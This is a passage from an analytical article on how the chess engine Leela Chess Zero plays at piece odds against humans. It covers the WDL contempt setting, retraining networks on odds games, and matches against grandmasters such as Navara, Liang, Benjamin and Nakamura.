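| Contempt adds $2s^2$ | 0.57 | 1.83 |
| New advantage $m'$ | −0.88 | −0.49 |
| New W / D / L | 2.9 / 52.6 / 44.5% | 17.3 / 45.6 / 37.1% |
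| New expected score | 0.29 | 0.40 |

Adding contempt turns the quiet move's 0.04 advantage into a 0.11 advantage for the sharp move. The order changes once $c$ passes about 0.8.

This result depends on the square. If contempt added the same amount to $m$ for both moves, it would favour the quiet one even more, because a small change in advantage has a large effect on the probabilities in a quiet position. For instance, adding 1 to each gives expected scores of 0.40 for the quiet move and 0.25 for the sharp one.

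There is also a good reason for squaring the sharpness. Suppose each player has $n$ decisions left and could go wrong at any of them. Lucky and unlucky errors partly cancel, so the spread of possible outcomes grows roughly with $\sqrt{n}$. The stronger player's average gain adds up over the decisions, so it grows with $n$. If $s$ measures the spread, this gain should therefore grow with $s^2$.

Real positions with the same evaluation can differ greatly in sharpness. ChessEngineLab's *Evaluating Sharpness using LC0's WDL* uses $s^2$ as a sharpness score, following a formula passed on by an Lc0 developer. In a 2021 game between Fabiano Caruana and Vachier-Lagrave, White was a piece and three pawns down, but Black had serious trouble developing. Stockfish's evaluation was about −0.5 and the sharpness score was 1.8. Another position with the same evaluation scored 0.14, so the same contempt setting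 would add about thirteen times as much to White's advantage in the Caruana game as in the other position.

ChessEngineLab also removed the queens and rooks from a level position, and the score fell from 0.31 to 0.16. Contempt would add about half as much after the exchanges as before them. This is how the setting discourages the exchanges that Neuman and Smerdon relied on, although the formula has no term for exchanges.

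### Ratings, draw rates and the search

Users enter a rating for the engine's side (WDLCalibrationElo) and the number of points by which the opponent is weaker (Contempt), and Lc0 works out $c$ from these. The rating also determines how accurately Lc0 assumes both players will play, and Lc0 widens or narrows the probabilities to match. *Using LC0's WDL to Analyze Games* shows the two effects separately in a game that Black won. Setting the rating to 2800 made draws less likely throughout the game but left the general course of the graph unchanged. A contempt of 100 in Black's favour then raised Black's winning chances and lowered White's.

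Lc0 also requires the draw rate that the network predicts from the starting position. Leela Chess Zero's *GM Matthew Sadler on WDL contempt* gives typical values of 0.65 for one recent family of networks and 0.43 for an older one. If wins and losses are equally likely, the starting position has a sharpness of 0.64 with the newer networks and 1.09 with the older ones. Without a correction, the same contempt would add almost three times as much to the older networks' evaluations.

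The first release had errors in these conversions. One bug made contempt too weak for networks that predict many draws. The rating model, designed for games between engines, was also very inaccurate for human ratings below 2800. To simulate a game between players rated 2700 and 2300, a user had to enter 2750 and 2550. Version 0.31 corrected both errors in 2024. Contempt settings from different versions are therefore hard to compare, and a contempt of 400 did not always correspond to 400 rating points.

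Contempt does not change the policy, which still comes from training on normal games. When the policy gives a sharp move a low prior, the search takes time to find that contempt has improved the move's evaluation. Leela Chess Zero's *The Lc0 v0.30.0 WDL rescale/contempt implementation* therefore recommends searching at least 10,000 nodes.

Contempt relaxes the assumption of perfect play only for the part of the game beyond the search tree. It makes the positions the search reaches look better for Lc0, but inside the tree the opponent still chooses whichever reply is worst for Lc0 by the adjusted evaluation. The developers stress that entering a low rating does not stop the search from finding tactics far beyond that level. In the trap example above, the search would still find the refutation, and contempt could only make the position after it look less hopeless.

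### LeelaKnightOdds from November 2023

The developers first suggested a rating of 2700 and a contempt of 250 for knight odds. Leela Chess Zero's *Play with knight odds against Lc0 on lichess* describes much more extreme settings for LeelaKnightOdds, a bot they put on Lichess in November 2023. The bot assumed a rating of 3300 for itself and 2800 for the human, which is a contempt of 500. Kaufman helped choose these values. The network was an ordinary one from a run called T81 and had not been trained on odds games.

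The bot ran on a laptop graphics card at about 25,000 nodes per second, so it reached the recommended 10,000 nodes in under half a second. It chose its first six moves somewhat randomly to avoid repeating itself, and it played quickly even when it had more time available. The developers expected it to perform at around 2600 in games at 5'+3" and intended it for players rated above 2400.

Almost three months and more than 1,800 games later, they published new estimates in Leela Chess Zero's *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess*:

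| Speed | Games used | Lichess rating | FIDE equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rapid (5'+5" or slower) | about 200 | 2800 | 2630 |
| Blitz (3'+2" to 5'+3") | about 140 | 3000 | 2700 |
| Bullet (1'+1") | about 180 | above 3400 | – |

In the bullet games, the bot won 178, drew two and lost none against players with an average rating of 2560. By then the developers had switched to another ordinary network, lowered contempt to 450 and capped sharpness at 2.5 to limit the bonus for positions the network rated as highly uncertain.

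Lc0's FIDE equivalent of 2630 in rapid is about 250 points above Komodo Dragon's performance in its three matches at the same handicap. Contempt is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Dragon played grandmasters in announced matches at 15'+10", while many of Lc0's opponents were anonymous and played unrated games for fun, often with less time. The developers noted that few of the games were against players with a FIDE rating above 2500, and that time forfeits and inaccurate ratings made the estimates rough.

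They also tried contempt at larger handicaps. The same update put the bots' rapid performance on Lichess at about 2250 for queen-for-knight odds and 1800 for full queen odds. At rook odds, they expected about 2650 when the bot had White and 2500 when it had Black. A rating of 1800 is respectable for an engine without its queen, although most serious club players could beat it at that speed.

### Navara against Lc0, March 2024

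David Navara was the first elite grandmaster to test the contempt bot in a public match. According to *Leela vs GM David Navara* (Naphthalin, 2024), Navara was the Czech number one, rated 2669 in classical chess, 2701 in rapid and 2688 in blitz. He agreed to play ten games on Lichess on 30 March, with Lc0 always playing White and starting without its b1-knight or g1-knight in alternate games. The time control would start at 5'+3" and could change after each pair of games depending on the score. One aim was to find out how much time a strong grandmaster needs for an even match at knight odds.

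For the match, the bot had a stronger ordinary network, BT4, and a volunteer's computer with four high-end graphics cards. Naphthalin gave the provisional settings as a rating of 3200 and a contempt of 200. Contempt had been 500 in November, but the corrections in version 0.31 make the two figures hard to compare.

Kaufman expected the bot to win at the opening time control. Since the match network went online, the bot had won 19 games, drawn three and lost two at 5'+3" against players with blitz ratings above 2500. In *Navara vs Leela Knight Odds Match*, Kaufman (2024) calculated a Lichess performance of 2956 from these games, compared with Navara's blitz rating of 2876, and called Navara an underdog at that speed. With an 80-point lead, the bot would be expected to score about six points from ten games. Kaufman's reservation, which proved important, was that Navara had more reason to play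 well than someone playing for fun.

Navara won six games, lost two and drew two. Sadler, who provided live commentary, reports in *GM David Navara* (2024) that Navara won the first two games easily and asked for less time to make the match more even. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) gives Navara's score at 3'+2" as four wins, a draw and a loss, so he must have gone back to that time control for the last two games after trying 3'+1".

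| Time control | Games | Lc0–Navara |
|---|---|---|
| 5'+3" | 1–2 | 0–2 |
| 3'+2" | 3–6, 9–10 | 1.5–4.5 |
| 3'+1" | 7–8 | 1.5–0.5 |

Given Navara's FIDE blitz rating, three points from ten games is a performance of about 2540, with a sampling error of roughly 100 points. This is well below the 2700 the developers had estimated for blitz. Chance could explain part of the difference, since Kaufman's forecast also rested on only 24 games.

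Preparation probably explains more of it. Navara told Sadler that he had played through over 250 of the bot's games by hand and worked out solid ways to develop his pieces. He also set himself five rules: keep the king safe, exchange queens when possible, keep the position simple and quiet, avoid lasting weaknesses and watch the clock. Exchanging queens and keeping the position quiet both make the game less sharp, which reduces how much contempt can add. In the tenth game he exchanged the right pieces, blocked every pawn advance that could have opened the position, and moved faster than the bot.

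### The fourth game

Lc0's first win came in game four, when Navara could not simplify or stabilise the position. Sadler thinks Navara's objective advantage did not shrink. Navara was running out of time with problems still to solve, and Lc0 kept adding to them.

On move 39, Lc0 pushed a pawn to d5. Navara captured it, and Lc0 gave check with a rook on e2. It then brought its other rook to the same file with 41.Rce1, which surprised everyone watching. Navara, playing Black, was still winning, but by now almost any mistake would lose him the game. He offered an exchange of rooks with 41...Re8. After the exchange, 43.g6+ drove his king to the back rank, and the pawn kept it there. Lc0 then recaptured with 44.cxd5, leaving Navara's knight on a6 hanging.

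Navara was about to be two pawns ahead, but his king was too badly placed. Lc0 took the knight, pinned the other against the king with 47.Ba3+ and won that one too. Navara resigned after move 63.

If Black was winning both before and after 41.Rce1, as Sadler believes, the move gained nothing against perfect play. But it required Black, who had very little time, to find a series of exact moves.

All of Lc0's points came from games that stayed complicated or reached an awkward ending. In the sixth game, it reached an endgame with only its king and pawns against a king, knight and pawns, and drew by giving away its last pawns to force stalemate. Navara lost the seventh on time, in a position that had turned against him while he was trying to convert his extra piece. In the eighth, Lc0 had a queen against a rook, knight and bishop, and Navara had to hold a draw after leaving the bishop hanging.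 Four games picked out after the fact are weak evidence, but they suggest that the bot's chances lay in positions like these.

Even with contempt, the bot still made some exchanges. In a blitz game the day before the match, it traded its dark-squared bishop for the one defending Black's king and later gave up its other bishop for an active knight. Sadler noticed that such trades often left the opponent's remaining pieces largely inactive behind Lc0's advancing pawns, even though the human was still ahead in material.

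### Does contempt know anything about people?

Contempt does not account for how humans go wrong. If the network gives two positions the same win, draw and loss probabilities, contempt adjusts both evaluations by the same amount, even if the human's winning move is an obvious recapture in one and a backward knight move that most people overlook in the other. The network may also rate an endgame that Lc0 plays without error in self-play as almost decided, so that contempt adds only a small bonus, even though grandmasters regularly misplay it.

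Sadler also doubts that a weaker opponent necessarily calls for wilder play, because the best approach depends on the strengths of both players. Someone who calculates well but plays endgames badly may be easier to beat in a quiet position, and the engine can't infer that from a single rating difference. Contempt uses only the two ratings and the network's own estimate of sharpness, whereas a human-like network, trained to predict the moves people actually play, could in principle make the distinction.

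Leela Chess Zero's developers reply that contempt doesn't need to describe human errors to be useful. The best settings they found for larger handicaps hardly differed from those for knight odds. They took this to mean that contempt mainly serves to get the engine through the opening sensibly and keep it out of forced exchanges, whatever the handicap.

This finding is hard to reconcile with the idea that contempt works by representing the opponent's weakness. Players who were an even match for the queen-odds bot were rated about a thousand Lichess points lower than those who were an even match for the knight-odds bot. If contempt had represented that weakness, its best value should have been far higher at queen odds than at knight odds.

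Contempt also spreads out the evaluations of badly lost positions, which $Q$ squeezes together, and this effect does not depend on the opponent. With $c = 2$, moves evaluated at −0.94 (1% win, 95% loss) and −0.90 (2% win, 92% loss) become −0.53 and −0.18, so the gap grows from 0.04 to 0.35. This alone could produce better openings, even against an opponent who made no mistakes beyond those the network had allowed for.

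The Navara match can't separate these effects, because Lc0 didn't also play him with contempt turned off. It does show that contempt left much room for improvement at knight odds. By Kaufman's account, the networks that the team later trained for specific handicaps were much stronger than Lc0 with contempt alone. In December 2024 a bot using one of these networks won six games and drew four at 3'+2" against Awonder Liang, a grandmaster rated almost the same as Navara. The training changed both the positions and the opponents the network learned from, so the improvement does not show that the best-reply assumption had been the main problem. The contempt bots also played especially badly when a bishop was missing, however weak the opponent was supposed to be, so that failure clearly had another cause.

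## The view that the networks have not seen such positions

A second explanation for poor play at odds is that the estimates from Lc0's network are unreliable from the first move, because the network was trained on normal games, and almost none of their positions resembled an odds position. If so, contempt can give only limited help, since a better assumption about the opponent changes how Lc0 uses the estimates but not the network that produces them. The remedy would be to train the network on games that start with a piece missing. Lc0's developers began doing this in 2024, and the knight-odds bot became far stronger.

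### What makes an odds start unfamiliar

Training corrects a network's output only for positions like those in its training games. For other positions, the network still returns a policy and a value, but these are extrapolations that have not been tested against game results.

Joshi generated sets of 100 self-play games at a higher and a lower temperature. No two games were still the same by move 4 at the higher temperature, or by move 30 at the lower one. But every game began with all 32 pieces. By the time one side captured a knight, both sides had usually moved pawns and developed pieces, and the side that lost the knight often had something in return. Knight odds combines features that hardly ever occur together: every pawn is on its starting square, nobody has castled, and one side is down a knight with no compensation.

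This could distort both of the network's outputs. The policy, which guides the search towards certain moves first, has learned which opening moves work with a complete army. If a standard developing move is bad without the b1-knight, the search starts with a bias towards that move and needs extra visits to overcome it. The value output has learned that the side a piece down loses, but it has had little training in which bad first move is the least bad, because no training games started from these positions.

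After about fifteen moves, most positions in a normal game are also new to the network, yet Lc0 plays them very well. A network can cope with a new arrangement of pieces if what it learned from similar ones still applies. The argument therefore holds only if a missing piece changes which moves are good in ways that the network can't learn from normal games.

### The missing bishops

The best evidence of this kind comes from the developers' first attempts at larger handicaps, when they still used ordinary networks with contempt. In Naphthalin's account for Leela Chess Zero, play got worse quickly as they removed more pieces or more valuable ones, and it was especially bad without bishops. The network "seemed to hallucinate them back into existence", and the bot neglected the resulting pawn weaknesses.

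In normal games, White often pushes a pawn to g3 and puts a bishop on g2, where it guards f3 and h3, which the pawn no longer protects. Without that bishop, Black's pieces can use those two squares for the rest of the game, because the pawn can't move back. A hypothetical network trained on thousands of examples of g3 with the bishop available might still give the move a high prior when the bishop is missing.

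The general decline with more missing material may also occur because every evaluation gets closer to −1, which shrinks the differences between moves even if the network evaluates the position accurately. But this would make queen odds harder for the network than bishop-pair odds, because both Kaufman and Naphthalin value the queen above two bishops. The developers found ordinary networks good enough to run a queen-odds bot, and they saw the worst play when bishops were missing. Unfamiliarity with the positions explains this better than evaluations being close to −1.

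"Hallucinate" is nevertheless the developers' interpretation of the bot's moves, and they did not report measuring the network. The input records where every piece stands, so the network does receive a board without the bishops, and the failure must lie in how little their absence changes its output. One could test this by comparing the network's policy for the same position with and without the bishop. The developers' description would be accurate if removing the bishop hardly changed the probability of g3, but if the probability fell sharply, the bad pawn moves would need a different explanation.

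In early 2024, the Leela Chess Zero project reported that an ordinary network played rook odds, two-knight odds and rook-and-knight odds well, without special training for any of them. This counts against a simple version of the argument, in which every missing piece ruins the network's judgement. But none of these handicaps removes a bishop, so some missing pieces may still mislead a network much more than others.

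Once the developers had a dedicated odds network, they released the bot LeelaPieceOdds, whose main list had 21 handicaps with White, six of which removed both bishops. They still left out handicaps that removed just one bishop, because the pawn structure would then favour squares of one colour far beyond the opening, which they considered unrealistic.

### A misjudged position from a normal game

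Joshi's numerical example comes from a game that started with all the pieces. He was testing search-contempt, which stops improving the opponent's replies after a set number of visits and samples from those found so far. In self-play with that limit set to five visits, White reached a roughly level position, which an ordinary PUCT search evaluated at 0.0. PUCT would have continued with Rd1, but search-contempt advanced a pawn to d6.

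Without any search, the network evaluated the position after d6 at 0.004, or almost exactly level. A deeper search gave −0.82. These values correspond to expected scores for White of 0.50 and 0.09. One move later the network's own evaluation had fallen to −0.34, which was still much too optimistic.

Joshi argues that ordinary self-play leaves errors like this uncorrected. A full search finds that d6 is bad and plays Rd1 instead, so the position after d6 never appears in the training games and the network is never trained on the result. The stronger the search, the more reliably it avoids positions that its network misjudges. With search-contempt set to a low limit, the program steers toward these positions. After a quick look through the games, Joshi thought that "interesting" positions were 20 to 30 times as common as in ordinary self-play.

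This is one position, which Joshi selected because it was striking, and the −0.82 is an engine's evaluation that could be wrong. Some tactics have to be calculated, so the position may also be hard to judge at a glance even for a network that has seen many similar ones. The game began with all the pieces on the board, so the example can't show how networks treat missing pieces. It does show that a network strong enough to beat any human can be very wrong about a position one move away from ordinary play, and an odds start is much further from ordinary play than that.

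### How the developers retrained the networks

The obvious remedy was to train the network on games played at odds. Kaufman and a developer who posts as Lucario6607 described the procedure in December 2025.

The trainer starts from an existing strong Lc0 network, which has already learned most of what matters in chess. Kaufman says that starting from scratch would take millions of games, though it might eventually produce stronger networks.

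Next, the trainer generates games in which a Leela network, sometimes with a contempt setting, starts a piece down against a human-like network. The team first used human-like networks made by others, including Elite 1, Elite 2, and Maia 1900 and Maia 2200, which are named for the level of play they imitate. Later, some members made their own.

According to Lucario6607, the number of games has grown from 100,000 to over 400,000. Joshi mentions about 200,000, and Kaufman gives an upper figure of 500,000. Even the largest of these figures is a little over one per cent of the 44 million games AlphaZero played.

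White always starts without a piece and uses the strong network, while Black always has the full army and uses the human-like one. Lucario6607 explains that the resulting network learns odds play for one colour and human play for the other. With Black to move, its policy favours replies that a person might choose, so the search can look for moves that people tend to answer badly. If the sides switched colours between games, the network would have to infer from the material which player was weaker, which would become difficult once the engine had won its piece back.

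Because the colours are fixed, the network can only give odds as White. To let the bot play Black, the developers wrote a version of Lc0 that swaps the colours before passing each position to the network.

Training then adjusts the network to fit the new games, and its value changes the most. Suppose a normal network gives White a 2% chance of winning and a 90% chance of losing at knight odds, so $Q$ is −0.88. If White wins 45% of the training games and loses 45%, the value should move close to 0. The new values also separate moves better. An opening that allows an early queen exchange might score 30% against the human-like network, and one that keeps the queens on might score 50%. These scores correspond to $Q$ values of −0.4 and 0, a difference the search can easily act on. Contempt produces a similar effect with a formula instead of training on results.

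A new network goes into a bot only if it does well in test matches, mostly against human-like networks of suitable strength. Kaufman runs the tests and decides which networks to use. Two members of the team, Johnsp and Tiiber, have trained networks that have not yet beaten the ones in use. Kaufman also tunes the search settings for each new network and handicap, and keeps an opening book that he updates from the bots' results. The gains against humans therefore reflect all of this work.

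Tests against human-like networks could in principle reward tricks that work only on those networks. One comparison suggests that the gains do carry over. In December 2025, a new queen-odds network, built on a larger base network than its predecessor, tested about 50 Elo stronger against other bots, and Kaufman thought the early results against people showed a similar or larger gain. (M Ansari, a player with about 1,400 games against the queen-odds bot, had not noticed any difference.)

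The main networks came from three volunteers known by their online names:

| Handicap | Trained by | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Knight | marcus98 | From autumn 2024 |
| Knight and rook, in one network | marcus98 | From December 2024, still in use a year later |
| Queen | Noah | Until August 2025 |
| Queen | naca fox | From August 2025 |
| Two knights | naca fox | In use by December 2025 |

Kaufman calls the first of them Marcus87, but the Lc0 team and Joshi both write marcus98.

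Leela Chess Zero's developers reported that retraining also made contempt unnecessary for recognising difficult positions. The bots needed fewer nodes to find reasonable moves, so one graphics card could play more games at once. They also reported better play at the larger handicaps, especially with several pieces missing. The unfamiliarity argument predicts this improvement, because those starting positions are the furthest from anything in normal self-play.

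### First results and the Lenderman match

A development version of the knight-odds bot received a retrained network in late September 2024. In *Amazing results of LeelaKnightOdds-Dev*, Kaufman reported that it had won 164 games, drawn five and lost none against humans rated at least 2400 on Lichess, at 3'+2" or slower. He calculated a performance rating of nearly 3300 on the Lichess scale, above Magnus Carlsen's blitz rating there. Before the Navara match in March, the contempt bot's results against players rated over 2500 had given a performance rating of 2956. The two samples are not quite comparable, since the contempt bot played all its games at 5'+3", which gives the human more time than 3'+2", but this alone cannot explain a gap of more than 300 points.

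These were casual games against people who could stop whenever they liked. Grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman, who had lost to Komodo at smaller handicaps, then played a longer series against Lc0 at knight odds, with 15 minutes per player plus 10 seconds a move. Marcogio9 reports that Lc0 won 14 games, drew two and lost two, and calls the match unofficial.

Another tally, attributed to Hissha from the Lc0 community, lists 19 wins, three draws and two losses for the bot. The two tallies are consistent if Lenderman played six more games after the first count, losing five and drawing one. Lc0's share of the points is similar in both, at 83% over 18 games and 85% over 24. Hissha's tally came with a warning that Lenderman began to play too fast after ten games, so both scores probably overstate the bot's strength.

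Lc0 scored 15 points in 18 games against Lenderman, which put it about 280 Elo above him, with a sampling error of roughly 100. Komodo Dragon had performed about 120 Elo below its grandmaster opponents in three matches at the same handicap and time control. If the opponents were of similar strength, the two engines were around 400 points apart. That is a large gap for programs that were close in strength at normal chess, and most of the likely causes are changes the Lc0 team had made for odds play. Contempt accounts for an unknown part of the gap, since the first odds networks were trained on games in which Leela played with contempt.

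### Liang and Navara

Awonder Liang's match is a closer comparison, because an ordinary Lc0 network had already played someone of his strength. Marcogio9 (2024), in *Leela vs GM Awonder Liang*, gave Liang's rating as 2687, close to Navara's, and his world ranking as 42nd. The match began on 12 December 2024 with a time control of 10'+5". The missing knight alternated between b1 and g1, and six wins by either side would decide the match. As in Navara's match, the time control could change after each pair of games.

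Kaufman (2024), in *GM Awonder Liang vs Leela Knight Odds Rapid match*, wrote that nobody had yet managed an even score against the odds network at any time control, and that an anonymous grandmaster had come closest with 4.5 points from ten games. Blass checked the games and found that one of the losses was at blitz. Without that game, the score at 15'+5" was level at 4.5 each. Kaufman expected a close match between Liang and the network.

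Lc0 won six games, lost one and drew seven. Leela Chess Zero gives the score at 3'+2" separately, and the rest follows by subtraction:

| Opponent | Time control | Games | Lc0–human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navara, March 2024 | 3'+2" | 6 | 1.5–4.5 |
| Navara, March 2024 | Other | 4 | 1.5–2.5 |
| Liang, December 2024 | 3'+2" | 10 | 8–2 |
| Liang, December 2024 | Other | 4 | 1.5–2.5 |

At 3'+2", Lc0 performed about 190 Elo below Navara and 240 above Liang. This suggests a gain of roughly 430 points in nine months, although the sampling error is around 170 points because there were so few games. Other leading grandmasters tried the bot at 3'+2" after the match, and Leela Chess Zero describes their results as similar, which makes it unlikely that Liang simply had a bad day.

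In the games at other time controls, by contrast, Liang won one and drew three, the same score that Navara made in his four. But two of Navara's games were at 3'+1", while Liang's were presumably at the scheduled 10'+5", where a human should do better. The bot Liang faced could therefore have been stronger than Navara's opponent despite the equal scores. Four games are too few to settle this, but they show that Liang was not outclassed at knight odds when he had more time.

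Navara's and Liang's matches differed in more than the network. Navara had studied the bot's earlier games closely. The sources give no comparable account of Liang's preparation, and older games would have been a less reliable guide for him because the developers had only recently finished the network he faced. Kaufman had also updated the opening book for Liang's match. This could matter a great deal in a handicap game, because a few bad opening moves by the bot can allow the exchanges that a human a piece ahead wants.

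The hardware also differed. Sadler notes that the bot Navara beat ran on four high-end graphics cards, while the later odds bots ran on a single card at the speed of bullet chess. More computing power normally helps an engine, but Kaufman (2025), in *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*, says tests of the odds bots showed that more thinking time would have hurt them. If the same was true of the contempt bot that Navara beat, its extra hardware may have made it play worse, and some of the 430 points would come from limiting the search.

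Navara also played all six of his 3'+2" games after winning the first two games of the match, whereas Liang presumably turned to blitz after four slower games, three of them drawn. These differences make the exact size of the gain uncertain, but they would have to be very large to reverse the result.

### New positions or new opponents?

The improvement after retraining fits both explanations, because every training game gave the network an odds position and an opponent who made human mistakes. Caleb Bash, a contributor to Kaufman's thread on the Liang match, explained the network's strength entirely in terms of the opponent. In his view, it plays the moves that maximise its expected score against a human-strength opponent, whereas a normal engine plays the best moves against another engine.

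In the same thread, Blass proposed a position that partly separates the two ideas. It comes from a game played by the old program Kaissa, which was in check and had two sensible-looking moves. It could block with 34...Re8 and lose the rook, or move its king with 34...Kg7 and allow a forced mate that begins with a sacrifice. Kaissa gave up the rook. Blass found that Komodo Dragon made the same choice, and he believed that LeelaKnightOdds would move the king.

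Brunetti (2024), in the same thread, objected that Black is losing in either case, even if White overlooks the mate. Kaufman answered that a 1% chance of saving the game is better than a 0.001% chance. Even a grandmaster might miss the sacrifice, while anyone would take the rook. The two sides have almost the same material in this position, so a missing piece can't be misleading a normal engine. If the odds network chooses the king move, it has learned something about opponents that is also useful in ordinary positions. Blass gave this as his belief and didn't report a test.

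The failures with missing bishops support the view that the networks have not seen such positions. An engine that overestimates its opponent should, if anything, be less likely to weaken the squares that its missing bishop would have guarded, since a perfect opponent would exploit those weaknesses. Retraining therefore probably helped in part by improving the networks' knowledge of the positions themselves.

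Two experiments would help separate the effect of training on odds positions from the effect of training on human mistakes. In the first, a new network would be trained on games that start at knight odds, with the same strong network playing both sides, so its training would include the positions but no human mistakes. If it opened much better than an ordinary network and scored better against grandmasters, unfamiliarity with the positions would explain much of the ordinary network's weakness at odds. A poor result would be harder to interpret, because White would lose nearly all of the training games and the evaluations might stay bunched near −1.

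The second experiment would train the network of an alpha-beta engine, such as Stockfish, for odds games. Kaufman thinks such an engine might then play them even better than Lc0, and he said in January 2025 that nobody had tried this. The search would still assume the opponent's best reply, so a large gain from the training would suggest that familiarity with the positions can produce much of the improvement without a change to that assumption. The experiment would not fully isolate the effect of familiarity, because results against human-like opponents would still shape the network's evaluations at the ends of the branches.

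The evidence so far shows only that ordinary networks misjudged some odds positions, most clearly those without bishops, and that training on such positions was part of a change that added hundreds of Elo points at blitz. It is unknown how much of that gain came from the positions and how much from the opponents.

### Benjamin at 60'+30"

The odds network's large wins were all at rapid or faster time controls. Joel Benjamin, who had not beaten Rybka at pawn odds or draw odds, agreed to play eight games at knight odds with an hour per game plus 30 seconds a move. Kaufman (2024), in *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*, wrote that this was the first time an engine had tried to give knight odds to a grandmaster, or even an international master, at a time control slower than rapid.

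Benjamin was 60 and rated 2473, well below his peak of 2620. He had won the US championship three times, had advised IBM's team before Deep Blue's 1997 match with Garry Kasparov, and probably had more experience of serious games against engines than anyone else. Kaufman thought this made him a tougher opponent than the average player with his rating. The original plan was for 90 minutes a game. Benjamin said he would do no worse with an hour, because at knight odds many moves win and he would mainly use the time to check that he had overlooked nothing.

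The match took place on Lichess from 25 to 27 January 2025. Lc0 played White with the network it had used against Liang, which marcus98 had trained on both knight and rook odds. It searched 20,000 nodes a move, which took about a second, while the same graphics card could be running up to a dozen other games.

Benjamin won the first two games. After three games the developers raised the limit to 30,000 nodes, and Lc0 won one of the remaining five and drew the other four. It drew the last game from a losing endgame. Blass (2025), in the same thread, quotes Kaufman's summary of two wins for Benjamin, one for Lc0 and five draws, so Benjamin won 4.5 to 3.5.

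Kaufman was unsure whether the higher node limit had helped or the better score in the last five games was luck. He saw a clearer difference between the two knights, as Lc0 struggled without the b1-knight but scored evenly without the g1-knight. It scored 1.5 points in four games without the b1-knight and two points in four games without the g1-knight. That half-point difference is too small to establish anything, but he also noticed that opening with the king's pawn seemed to work well without the g1-knight and less well without the b1-knight.

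Lc0's performance rating was about 2430, with a sampling error of roughly 75 points. Komodo Dragon's had been about 2380 at knight odds in rapid games. Lc0 therefore did about as well as Dragon, against a grandmaster who had four times the starting time and three times the increment. Kaufman took the result as proof that beating grandmasters in a classical match at knight odds was a realistic goal for the near future.

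Even with training on odds positions, the bot was much weaker in this match than its blitz results suggested. Benjamin had prepared by playing many faster games against it. Shortly before the match, his record at knight odds at 10'+3" was one win, 14 draws and 62 losses. The win came in November, before the latest network was installed. Blass found that Benjamin lost 34 games and drew seven in the first three weeks of January, scoring about 9% against the same network he then beat in the match with 56%. The difference between the two scores is around 450 Elo points, as much as the estimated gain between the Navara and Liang matches.

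Kaufman had warned that time trouble decided many of the practice games and that those games would not predict the result of a match with about seven times as much thinking time. Benjamin may also have used them to experiment. But the day after Benjamin's match ended, Fabiano Caruana, then ranked second in the world, played nine games at knight odds against the bot at 3'+2", drawing one and losing eight.

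## The view that the score measures the human's errors and clock

Benjamin and Caruana played at knight odds within days of each other. Benjamin, though lower-rated, had far more time and did far better. According to a third explanation of the odds results, this difference in time matters more than anything the engine does. On this view, the human starts with a winning position, and the score measures how often he spoils it, given his strength and the time he has.

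### A game the engine cannot spoil

A mistake, judged against perfect play, is a move that turns a win into a draw or a loss, or a draw into a loss. A player in a lost position can't make one, so if knight odds is objectively lost for the engine, the engine makes no mistakes by this standard until the human has made one. In the forum thread *Queen for Knight challenge* (Kaufman, 2026), Graham Laight concluded that the odds bots can't win or even draw unless the human blunders.

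A toy calculation that leaves out the engine's strength shows how much the result can depend on the human. Suppose a game has 40 moves on which a slip would throw away the win, and the player slips on 2% of them. His chance of getting through the game without a slip is $0.98^{40}$, or 45%. With more time he might slip on only 1% of these moves, which would raise his chance to 67%. With a bigger lead, one that survives one slip but not two, the player who slips 2% of the time keeps the win in 81% of games.

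### An amateur with an extra queen

*When do brains beat brawn in chess* gives results at four sizes of handicap for the amateur who needed about fifty games to beat Stockfish at rook odds. He estimated his FIDE strength at about 1100 and played Stockfish 14 at the highest level Lichess offers, where it takes about a second per move.

| Handicap | Size (Naphthalin) | The amateur's results |
|---|---|---|
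| Knight | 3.0 | Lost all of a few games |
| Rook | 4.6 | Won about 2% |
| Two bishops | 7.0 | Won about 50% |
| Queen | 9.0 | Won about 90% |

His results improve steadily with the size of the lead, as the human-error view predicts. He tried to avoid blunders and exchange pieces, because exchanges make a lead proportionally larger. By the point values taught to beginners, a player who is a queen up starts with 39 points against 30, and has 27 against 18 once all the knights and bishops are gone. He found rook odds hard because the extra rook stays in the corner until late in the game, so in the opening he was in effect playing Stockfish with equal material.

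He meant the experiment to test whether people with greater resources could defeat a more intelligent machine. Several readers replied that Stockfish was the wrong engine to use, because it assumes a perfect opponent and its developers had not tuned it for odds games. His results therefore give only a lower bound on how well an engine can play without its queen. One reader added that in lost endgames Stockfish's king often runs away to delay mate, which makes the win easier because the king no longer helps the defence.

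### Jerusalem, November 2025

Engines tuned for odds had rarely played humans at a slow time control before 29 November 2025, when 19 players met at a chess club in Jerusalem. Blass organised the event and paid for part of it. The time control was 90 minutes plus 30 seconds per move, there were prizes for wins and draws, and the setting ruled out secret computer help. Seventeen of the players received rook odds. Their ratings ranged from 1900 to 2463, with international master Yannay Ben Ari the highest rated. Lc0 moved at blitz speed and played up to 12 games at once on one graphics card.

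Lc0 won 18 of the 31 rook-odds games, drew eight and lost five, for a performance rating of 2321. According to Leela Chess Zero, the five human winners all simplified into winning endgames. The 18 losers went wrong in deep complications that a master can usually work out with enough time, and they seldom made obvious blunders. Typically, Lc0 gradually reduced its disadvantage, then one serious error by the human made the game close, and smaller errors decided it.

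Kaufman also looked up the humans' accuracy on Lichess, a percentage based on how much each move lowers the player's winning chances, as estimated by Stockfish. Nobody won with less than 97%, while some players lost with 90 to 92%. High accuracy is to be expected in the wins, because someone who starts a rook ahead and wins has usually kept his winning chances high throughout, and a long won endgame adds many moves that score close to 100. The losing figures are more informative, because they show that a player can start a rook ahead, play most of his moves well and still lose.

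### Nakamura's blitz and bullet matches

At blitz, the same handicaps were not enough for Nakamura, who was then ranked second in the world, according to The Spectator Australia's *Man and machine* (2025). He had lost narrowly to Komodo in 2016. In spring 2025 he played 16 games against the knight-odds bot at three minutes plus two seconds a move. Kaufman (2025), in *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!*, reports that Nakamura won the first game, drew two and lost 13, ten of them in a row.

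Nakamura had planned to play three games but kept playing, hoping for a second win. The missing knight was always the one on g1. He scored 12.5%, while other players in the world's top 50 had scored 4% in 80 games against the same version, without winning any. Kaufman thought Nakamura would have done better with some opening preparation and less talking to his audience, although Nakamura regularly wins a weekly online blitz tournament while talking.

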